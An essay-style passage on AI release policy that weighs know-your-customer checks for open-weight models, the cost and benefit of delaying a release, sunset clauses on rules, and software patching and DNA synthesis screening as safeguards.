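Customer checks can apply even to open-weight models. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes that the developer of such a model often also sells access to it on its own servers. Checks there would not stop someone with a private copy, but they would inconvenience attackers who cannot run a large model themselves.

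A developer can release a delayed model later but can't recall one whose weights are already public. Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a release is worth $10 million a month to its users, and three more months of testing have a 1% chance of revealing a danger that would have cost $5 billion. The delay costs $30 million and saves $50 million on average. If the chance of finding the danger is only 0.5%, the average saving falls to $25 million, which is less than the delay costs. If nobody tests the model or repairs any software during those months, the delay still costs users $30 million but prevents no harm.

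A reversible decision may still never be reversed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* points out that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or taking it off the market, as OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o for its paying customers illustrates. Setting a rule to expire on a fixed date unless it is renewed would avoid some of this reluctance, whether the rule restricts something or permits it.

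Unlike the other measures, patching and screening work against models that are already public, including foreign ones. A DNA manufacturer can also tighten its screening now and relax it later if the rules block too many legitimate laboratories.
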